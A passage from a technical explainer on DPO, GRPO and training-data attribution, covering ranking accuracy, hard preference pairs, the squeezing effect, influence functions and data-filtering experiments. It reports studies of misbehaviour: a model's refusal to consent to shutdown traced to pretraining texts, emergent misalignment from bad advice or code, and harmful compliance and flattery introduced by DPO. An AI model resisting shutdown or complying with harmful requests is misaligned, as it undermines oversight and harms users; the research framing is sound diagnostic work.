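Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the frozen reference model. The implicit reward $r(y)$ is $\beta$ times the rise in a response's log-probability since training began. The reward margin is the difference between the two responses' rewards, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts it into a predicted probability that people prefer $y_w$. The developer chooses $\beta$, often 0.1 or 0.01. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller move away from the reference model is enough to make the loss small.

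The formula is easier to read with the terms grouped by model. Let $\delta$ be a model's lead for the preferred response, $\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, \sigma\big(-\beta(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\, \nabla_\theta \delta_\theta$$

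Training starts with the model equal to the reference, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, even those the reference badly misranks. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in the gradient starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the margin grows, so badly misranked pairs get no extra weight.

According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO's preference decisions describe how the model reweights responses relative to the reference. This makes it easy to confuse two measures of success. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, while ranking accuracy is the share in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Suppose the rejected response's log-probability is 50 nats higher than the preferred one's under the reference, and training cuts this gap to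 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ and the loss has dropped to 0.127, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. It still counts as wrong for ranking accuracy, because the model gives the rejected response about ten trillion times the probability of the preferred one.

### How often models misrank

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy for open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total probability and 54% by average probability per token, where guessing would give 50%. The first figure is low partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers the total probability.

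These scores overstate the problem a little. On UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which random guessing would do about once in 24 tries. It is also unclear which of the datasets each model had trained on, so a low score doesn't always mean a model failed on its own training data.

A second experiment avoids this uncertainty. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, the usual stopping point, the models had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had begun to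 rise. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar delay with unknown facts, many of which the model fit only well past the usual stopping point.

### The price of correcting a pair

Suppose the reference favours the worse response by $c$ nats, so $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -c$. The loss on that pair is then $-\log \sigma(\beta(\delta_\theta + c))$. The ranking is right when $\delta_\theta \geq 0$, and the loss falls as $\delta_\theta$ rises, so the ranking is right exactly when

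$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \leq -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

This is Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues. The table shows the results for $\beta = 0.1$. The third column gives the gradient factor just before the ranking flips, relative to its value at the start of training.

| Reference's lead for the worse response, $c$ | Loss at which the ranking flips | Gradient factor left at that point | Agreement needed for perfect training to flip it |
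|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 54% | 73% |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 24% | 88% |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 1.3% | 99.3% |

A lead of 50 nats is easy to reach over a whole response. If both responses have 200 tokens, the preferred one only has to be less probable by an average of 0.25 nats per token. If both average a log-probability of −1 nat per token, the preferred one only has to be 50 tokens longer. Chen and colleagues indeed found that the hard pairs were much longer than the easy ones.

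Earlier training therefore determines how far DPO must move the model on each pair before the ranking changes. The theorem doesn't show that the model can't move that far. The gradient factor never reaches zero, and the loss threshold depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the ranking of a pair with a 50-nat error flips at a loss of 0.474, although the model still has to move just as far as it would with a larger $\beta$.

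The last column of the table comes from another of their results. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the better response, and training reaches the optimum using the true value of $\alpha$, the final model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and 90% agreement, perfect training moves the log ratio by 22 nats, which is enough to correct an error of 20 nats but not one of 50. Some misrankings therefore remain even when the objective is fully optimized, because it balances people's preferences against staying close to the reference model.

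Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, base their criticism of DPO on the same condition. When the reference is wrong enough, even the optimum of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method from which DPO derives, ranks the worse response higher. They point out that developers use DPO because the reference is imperfect, and they propose extra constraints that require the preferred response to rank higher. They also argue that the gradient becomes so weak near the flip that training gets stuck. The table supports this for errors of 50 nats, but at 10 nats more than half of the gradient factor remains.

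The trade-off explains only a small part of the observed misranking. Chen and colleagues calculated that, with perfect training and typical values of $\beta$, four preference-tuned models would have reached ranking accuracies of 93% to 99%. The models' actual accuracies were 40% to 42%.

### When correcting more pairs doesn't help

Stopping training while the model still misranks some pairs may be the right choice. Chen and colleagues also measured the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's own response to another model's. They followed Pythia 2.8B through an epoch of DPO, using a judge based on GPT-4 to assess 500 responses to training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights were still close to the reference model's. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still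 improving. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margins between preferred and rejected responses too far damages the model's ability to write, which it mostly acquired in pretraining.

Chen and colleagues explicitly don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A model could rank every pair correctly and still write badly. So a model that still misranks a pair doesn't necessarily behave worse than one that has learned to rank it correctly.

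Newer work supports this separation, although it mostly measures things other than the number of corrected pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on pairs of maths solutions in all four combinations of correct and incorrect. The base model scored about 71.1%, and the trained models scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Even training on pairs that preferred an incorrect solution to a correct one improved the score, so the model evidently learned something useful from them other than which answer was right.

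Better ranking doesn't guarantee better writing in newer models either. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares several methods that train on ordered lists of responses, all of which brought the models' ordering closer to the target. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with one of them, PL-DPO, won only 48.6% of comparisons against its base model.

Accuracy on new pairs can also level off early. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on about 21,000 comparisons. The model's accuracy at predicting people's choices on held-out comparisons, with three possible answers, rose from 36.5% to 54.4% in two epochs, then stayed near 56% for the next three. These results don't show how many training pairs the model still misranked.

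### Which pairs are hard

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether some preference pairs are consistently harder than others. It defines a pair's learned step as the step after which its reward margin stays above 0.4. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.01, reaching that margin means raising the log-probability of the preferred response by 40 nats relative to that of the rejected one. The paper measures this on pairs outside the training set, so the learned step shows when the model has learned enough from other examples to stay above the margin on that pair.

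Gao and colleagues followed 300 such pairs through 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned the pairs in a very similar order across runs, even when the training data differed. Computing learned steps for a whole dataset would take a lot of compute, so they used validation loss instead. They trained models on one half of the data, calculated the DPO loss on the other half, and averaged over three splits. This loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with the learned step.

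Hard pairs lowered the quality of the trained models. When Gao and colleagues trained on pairs in order from easy to hard, the win rate first rose and then declined as the hard ones arrived. They checked three possible explanations with Mistral-7B on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs:

- If the hard pairs were mislabelled, swapping the labels of the hardest 40% should have helped, but it didn't.
- If the sudden change in the type of data made the model forget earlier pairs, mixing random pairs into every batch should have helped, but it didn't either.
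- If the learning rate was wrong, changing it should have prevented or delayed the decline, and it did neither.

Swapping all the labels is a crude test for mislabelling, because if 30% of the hard pairs were mislabelled, the swap would correct those and make the other 70% wrong. But a more selective test also suggests that mislabelling is not the main problem. Using a separate reward model to find and swap only the suspicious labels in UltraFeedback raised Mistral's win rate only from 12.5% to 13.1%.

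Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of the data, adding the hardest pairs last. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. The limit is probably skill more than storage, since pairs near the point where Mistral's performance began to decline had correct labels but required things like adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino.

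The three pairs with the highest loss look different, in that their preferred responses are long-winded or gushing. One prompt asks whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a text. The rejected response is "Yes." and the preferred one opens with "Oh my gosh!" In the three easiest pairs, the gushing response is the rejected one. So a model that has learned from most of the data to avoid this style will confidently get the hardest pairs wrong. The paper's appendix calls such pairs likely mislabelled. They resemble the odd refusal among helpful answers, because similar examples train the model to do the opposite.

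*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes catching such errors by treating pairs that the model strongly contradicts as possible label flips. In a simulation where all the wrong labels were on clear-cut comparisons, the method flagged 95% of them and only 0.8% of the correctly labeled pairs. Real data also contains close calls, where wrong labels are harder to identify.

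### Two opposite rules for selecting pairs

Gao and colleagues turned their finding into a method called Selective DPO, which keeps the easiest pairs and trains on them from easy to hard. Keeping half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. The method tends to favour longer responses, but the gains remained after correcting for length (from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral).

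Mistral scored 30.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after ordinary DPO, but only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of maths examples, many of which are hard, and to a chatty answer style that broke the required format. Keeping 60% of the pairs raised the score to 28.6%.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward margin, which they call the reward gap. They argue that DPO's gradient factor is larger when the gap is small, so the model has the most left to learn from these pairs. The factor keeps growing as the gap becomes negative, which means the model ranks the pair opposite to its label. Qi and colleagues regard negative gaps as undesirable, but their rule still keeps those pairs.

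Both rules use essentially the same quantity. The validation loss is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, so a pair with a small margin has a high loss, and both rules would sort the pairs identically if they used the same model. Gao and colleagues would then discard the pairs that Qi and colleagues keep.

The two studies measured difficulty with different models. Gao and colleagues used models trained from the same starting point on half of the same dataset. Qi and colleagues compared a preference-trained Llama 3 model with its earlier SFT version, then used the selected pairs to train a different model, Tulu 3. A pair could therefore be hard for Gao's models but easy for the preference-trained Llama 3 model.

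This probably explains only part of the conflict, because examples that are difficult for one model seem to be difficult for others too. Qi and colleagues got similar results when they measured gaps with Gemma 2 or Tulu 3 models. Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly worse with a 3-billion-parameter model's ordering than with its own.

The evidence for small gaps is also weaker than the headline results suggest. On UltraFeedback, training on the selected tenth gave a win rate of 19.5%, compared with 16.8% for the full dataset. But a random tenth reached 17.5%, so some of the gain came from training on less data. Corrected for length, the win rates for the selected tenth and the full dataset were both 18.4%. The advantage was clearer on another dataset, Skywork, where the length-corrected win rates were 20.6% for the selected tenth, 19.6% for a random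 tenth and 18.1% for the full dataset.

Qi and colleagues also report beating Selective DPO, the method of Gao and colleagues, but their comparison wasn't a direct test of it. They describe the method as choosing pairs by policy margin and a reward model's uncertainty, which doesn't match the procedure in Gao's paper, and they kept 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept half.

One of Qi and colleagues' own results suggests how both groups could be partly right. They trained reward models on the pairs with the smallest gaps in SHP, a dataset of human preferences. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 62.8% with the smallest 5% of gaps, 70.6% with the smallest 10%, and 70.1% with the full dataset. The pairs with the very smallest gaps may therefore include many bad ones, while those with slightly larger gaps may be difficult but useful. Toneva and colleagues found a similar pattern among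 often-forgotten images. Qi and colleagues don't report results for a random 5%, which would have shown how much of the drop came from using less data.

### The squeezing effect

DPO can also make the preferred response less likely while its margin over the rejected one grows. Lowering the probability of one response has to raise the probability of others, and Ren and Sutherland showed that most of the freed probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect.

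This effect follows from the softmax gradient. Training a model away from one token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's probability, so the most likely of those tokens rises most. The table shows one such step of size 1 for a prompt with four possible one-token responses. The last column adds an equally strong upward push on the preferred response, as DPO does.

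| Response | Before | After pushing down the rejected response | After pushing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | 90.0% | 95.7% | 82.1% |
| Preferred in the data | 6.0% | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Another response | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Rejected in the data | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The downward push alone cuts the preferred response's probability by more than half, even though the rejected response had a probability of only 1%. With both pushes, the side effects on the other responses' logits cancel out and the preferred response's probability rises.

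In longer responses, this cancellation breaks down. Once the two responses differ, the model predicts each one's next token from different preceding text, so the upward and downward pushes act on different predictions. Ren and Sutherland note that the full process is then more complicated than their basic analysis describes.

Their measurements on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models still fit it. During DPO, the probability of nearly every response they tracked fell, including rephrasings of the preferred one. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, faster than that of the preferred response itself had risen during SFT, from −130 to −90.

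The effect is strongest when the rejected response was already very unlikely and the model has a clear favourite, which is common when the pairs come from people or another model. In the burglary example, suppose the rejected response is a set of instructions the model would never have written, and its favourite is a different set. Making the first set less likely could then make the second more likely. The pair would have a low loss, but the model might become more likely to help the burglar. Pairs sampled from the model itself carry less of this risk because the rejected response is something it might write.

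As a counterintuitive remedy, Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable, and then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, this model won only 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) addressed the same problem in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model that handles both images and text. The base model scored 84.9% on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding. Ordinary DPO left that score unchanged, while SFT raised it to 86.2%. A version of DPO that weakens the push against responses to which the model already assigns low probability reached 89.6%. That version also included a gentler SFT stage and fresh rejected responses generated by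 the model itself, so the weaker push may not account for the whole gain.

### Responses the model never samples

SFT and DPO supply the text that the model should learn. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce it first. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, write GRPO's objective as a contrast between correct and incorrect responses, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards:

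$$\sqrt{q(1 - q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of correct responses in the group. If no response succeeds, $q$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose a model gives the desired response once in a thousand tries and GRPO samples eight responses at a time. The group contains at least one success 0.8% of the time, so the model has to see the prompt about 125 times to get one. If the model gives the desired response once in a million tries, it has to see the prompt about 125,000 times. SFT would raise the probability of that response each time the model sees the prompt, with a gradient at nearly full strength.

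The barrier isn't absolute, because success on related prompts can raise the probability of the desired response until it starts to appear, and a reward that gives partial credit can distinguish between failures. But reinforcement learning has its own form of squeezing, which can make rare responses rarer. Huo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and regularly measured how many competition problems it could solve in at least one of 128 attempts. That number didn't rise steadily during training, whether they used 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions. They attribute this to probability concentrating on solutions the model already favoured.

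To counter it, they alternated GRPO with a stage in which the model imitates some of its own earlier responses, favouring the less likely ones. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve 63.3% of one set of competition problems within 128 attempts, 10 points more than with GRPO alone. The method still relies on responses that the model has sampled at least once. If the model never produces a behaviour, developers usually need to supply examples of it before reinforcement learning starts.

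## Can influence functions tell which examples taught a behaviour?

A developer who finds an unwanted behaviour after post-training will want to know which examples taught it. They could remove one example at a time, retrain the model and compare, but that takes a training run for every example. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing each example. The estimates are accurate for simple models but often poor for deep networks. Other methods do better, but they can also fail because some behaviours don't come from any small group of examples.

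### Gradient, inverse curvature, gradient

Suppose training has reached the minimum of the average loss, where the gradients of all the examples cancel out. If one example $z$ then gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves. To a first approximation, the change in the model's weights satisfies

$$H\,\Delta\theta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta = -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

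Here $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures curvature, or how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. Multiplying $\Delta\theta$ by the gradient of some other text $q$ gives the change in the loss on $q$, and from this comes the influence of $z$ on $q$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

A positive value means that training on $z$ makes $q$ more likely. With $n$ training examples, removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the loss on $q$ should rise by about $\mathcal{I}/n$. To study a behaviour, researchers choose a $q$ that displays it, such as burglary instructions.

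The gradient of $z$ gives the direction in which that example pushes the weights, and the gradient of $q$ shows which changes to the weights affect $q$. The inverse curvature accounts for how strongly all the other examples resist the push. If the loss curves 100 times more steeply in one direction than in another, the same push moves the weights a hundredth as far in the steeper direction. Ren and Sutherland's formula also compares two gradients, but it describes a single training step, while the influence function estimates where the model would settle.

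A Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so nobody can compute one for a large model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 256 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 16 million entries each. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature along each direction these matrices define. A small constant called damping is added to every curvature to prevent division by values near zero.

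This made influence estimates possible for models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was a dialogue in which an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential pretraining texts merely shared phrases with the query, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from its crew.

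Influence was also widely spread. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted, no single text would have raised the response's log-probability by more than 1 nat. They analysed only pretrained models, so their results concern how a response became available to the model rather than why post-training favoured it.

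### Influence on itself and on others

Setting $q = z$ gives an example's self-influence, an estimate of how much worse the model would do on that example without training on it. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) uses it to approximate Feldman's memorization score without retraining. A version that is faster to compute leaves out the curvature, leaving only the squared length of the example's gradient. In *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023), this score was high on average for jumbled text and text from the wrong domain. But gradients shrink as a model fits an example, so this score can be low for an example the model has memorized completely.

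Developers care more about cross-influence, the effect of an example on the model's predictions for other examples. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of influence, and the difference matters for examples the model never learns. In the earlier case of one borderline request with 90 helpful answers and 10 refusals, the model fits the refusals badly, yet they raise its probability of refusing from zero to 10%. A model that memorizes random pairings of harmful prompts with stock refusals fits its data perfectly but learns nothing from the pairings about any other prompt.

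Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. They measured how much training on a document improved predictions of that document (its memorization score) and how much it changed predictions of held-out text. The hardest documents had low memorization scores because even the models that trained on them predicted them badly. Documents with higher scores had more influence on held-out text up to a score of 0.4. Above that, their greatest influence on any held-out document dropped sharply, perhaps because many were low-quality text with nothing to transfer. Most held-out documents received almost no influence from any single training document. Whether a model fits an example therefore doesn't reliably predict how the example affects the rest of the model's behaviour.

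### Why the estimates go wrong in deep networks

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates are fairly accurate for small image classifiers but often wrong for deep and wide networks.

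*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence estimates with the actual effect of deleting an example and retraining from scratch. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The estimates correlated much better, at 0.81 to 0.99, with the effect of nudging the finished model to do worse on one example while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they were. Bae and colleagues argue that this effect is still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. But the linear approximation behind the estimates became sharply less accurate as they removed more of the data, which is a problem for anyone who wants to filter out a tenth of a dataset. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reports that the estimates predict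 the effect of further fine-tuning only for a short stretch before losing accuracy.

Influence functions can also miss harmful fine-tuning data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, which was enough to undo its safety training. When half the data was harmful, three influence methods ranked a harmful example as the most influential at least 92% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, the best of them did so 7% of the time, while comparing the model's internal representations of the texts did so 98% of the time. But only about half of the 20 examples that this comparison ranked highest were harmful, and only 16% were for a Mistral model.

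However, a high-ranking example that doesn't display the behaviour may still have helped teach it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported certain facts. They then examined the ten most influential sentences for each test item that only the full model got right. Up to 86% of these sentences contained the relevant construction, but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself", and at most 35% stated both halves of a fact. Many of the others were indirectly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

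Facts were also hard to remove. Removing the supporting sentences from a model's Wikipedia training corpus lowered its accuracy on the facts the corpus covered only slightly, from 20.5% to 17.3%.

### Filtering OLMo's fine-tuning data

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tested whether attribution could remove behaviours from a language model by filtering its fine-tuning data. They took OLMo 3 7B after midtraining and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the SFT data that its developers had used. They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during fine-tuning:

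- using bold and other formatting;
- presenting both sides of an issue;
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
- leaning towards liberal answers;
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions;
- telling users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

Rosser and Lee scored every document for its likely contribution to each behaviour using four methods. The first was EK-FAC, and the second was a probe trained to tell responses that strongly show a behaviour from responses that don't. The third compared how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on each document with how it changed them on prompts that elicit the behaviour. In the fourth, a language model read and scored each document. Rosser and Lee then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of documents, retrained from the midtrained model, and compared the result with removing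 the same number at random.

For most behaviours, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model validate feelings any less. Filtering with the probe did seem to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model also scored like the midtrained one on every other behaviour, so it had probably failed to become an assistant.

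The most surprising result came from the experiment on bold text, because it didn't depend on attribution. Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the share of responses with bold text didn't fall. Deleting the markers comes close to training against a behaviour, whereas the other experiments only removed examples. It is still weak counter-training, since many of the documents are about code or maths and may have had little bold text. Also, if one bold phrase was enough for a response to count, the measure wouldn't show a fall in the amount of bold text per response.

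Training on the coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the presentation of both sides. Bold formatting and validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal didn't increase. Filtering clearly reduced only refusal, and adding the documents that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for refusal restored it in the model trained on coding data. Refusal, the most safety-relevant of the seven behaviours, therefore depended most on particular fine-tuning examples.

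### A control with known bad data

These failures could mean that the attribution methods don't work. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad data also behaves badly elsewhere. They then used each method to choose 6,000 documents to remove.

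| Method for choosing what to remove | Risky-advice documents among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked. EK-FAC did hardly better than random removal. Its lead was 1.8 points, which is only about one standard error because each rate comes from 800 answers. EK-FAC removed more of the bad documents than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment. Either the activation method found documents that caused more misalignment, or results vary considerably between training runs.

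The control was much easier than the main experiment because half of the data was bad, all the bad data had the same theme, and anyone reading it could see what was wrong. The control shows that the better methods can find a concentrated, visible cause, but not that they would find one hidden in thousands of ordinary answers.

### Spread over the data, or there already

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the behaviours that survived. Fine-tuning may teach them through weak signals in nearly every document, or the midtrained model may already contain assistant personas with these behaviours, which almost any assistant-style data would bring out.

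If the signal is spread across many examples, filtering fails even with perfect attribution. Suppose a behaviour reaches full strength after 1,000 suitable documents and the dataset has 20,000. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each has practically no influence, although together they cause the behaviour. Removing a quarter of them changes nothing either. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining, which removes the effect of particular examples, from unlearning, which removes a whole behaviour. Retraining without the filtered documents untrains them perfectly, but it unlearns the behaviour only if the remaining data, including data from earlier stages, doesn't also teach it.

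Several results support the second explanation. The instruction data in OLMo 3's midtraining includes a dataset that its developers reused for SFT. The midtrained model often failed to stay on the question and gave usable assistant answers only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after Rosser and Lee's fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," it moved closer to the fine-tuned model on most behaviours and matched it on some. Much of the apparent change from fine-tuning was therefore just the model staying in its role as an assistant. A clear gap remained for bold formatting, refusal and validation of feelings, the same three behaviours that coding data brought out less.

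But midtraining can't be the whole explanation. Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the model from before midtraining, which almost never gave a usable assistant answer. After four times as much training, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours, which must have come from pretraining, the fine-tuning data, or both. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validation of feelings, and the gap between training on coding data and on the full mixture was larger. Midtraining therefore seems to have made the behaviours harder to filter out.

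Different explanations may apply to different behaviours. It seems the midtrained model would present both sides anyway once it behaved as an assistant. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened validation of feelings, but through more documents than filtering removed. These results also come from a small adapter and a 1% sample of the data. The model still gave usable answers only half the time, compared with 98% for the official version.

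### Tracing harmful compliance to preference pairs

Attribution has worked better on a behaviour that a later training stage clearly introduced. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies a flaw in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused requests such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused these requests on their own, but often complied if they came with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

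The researchers fed both models' responses to 150 such prompts into the SFT model and recorded its average activations. They subtracted the activations for the refusals from those for the harmful responses to get a direction for the behaviour. For each preference pair, they likewise subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one, then ranked the pairs by how closely this direction matched the behaviour's. The top-ranked pairs contained requests for explicit or demeaning content in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused.

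Removing the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful compliance by 63%, with no loss on tests of maths, instruction following or excessive refusal. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in maths. Twenty language models had written the dataset's responses, and removing the responses from the four worst models reduced harmful compliance by 84%. At 30,000 pairs, the probe beat both a gradient-based method and a language-model judge, though both did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

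This is more consistent with the OLMo 3 results than it may seem. Both studies succeeded in changing how often a model refuses, and in both, the training stage under study had changed that behaviour. Preference pairs also make attribution easier, because the two responses answer the same prompt and subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share. Filtering still left more than a third of the harmful compliance in place.

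Goodfire also found a group of pairs in which the preferred response refused a harmful request and the rejected one complied. After DPO, the model complied with similar test prompts more often than before, so these pairs did not have their intended effect. Since the SFT model had refused, the likely cause was other pairs in the same dataset rather than a tendency left over from pretraining.

A second study, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), looks for such problems before training. It runs each preference pair through a model, identifies the concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses, and predicts which ones DPO will strengthen. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the models then learned. On Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 pairs used for Olmo 3, the method traced weaker safeguards to pairs that presented harmful requests as fiction. Correcting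 the data restored refusals but only partly fixed two other problems, invented web links and flattery in response to nonsensical physics questions. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product, so independent tests would be valuable.

The accompanying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), tested the fixes on traits that the researchers had planted. To plant a trait, they rewrote 5% of the SFT responses and added the trait to 5% of the preference pairs. One trait was mentioning goblins, which the model then did in about half of its responses, even on unrelated topics. Removing the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness or formality. Three other methods reduced the traits more consistently: steering the model's activations towards the trait during training, subtracting a score for the trait from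 the reward, and asking for the trait in the training prompt so that the model doesn't learn it as a default. If filtering doesn't remove a behaviour, changing how the model trains on the same data may therefore still reduce it.

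## How easily does fine-tuning change safety-relevant behaviour?

Deleting a quarter of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data left most of the model's behaviours in place, but behaviour looks much easier to change in other experiments. A few thousand examples of bad code can turn a polite assistant into one that praises Nazis, and about a hundred examples of good code can largely undo this. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning builds new behaviour from so few examples or only selects a tendency the model already had from pretraining.

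### Bad code, bad answers

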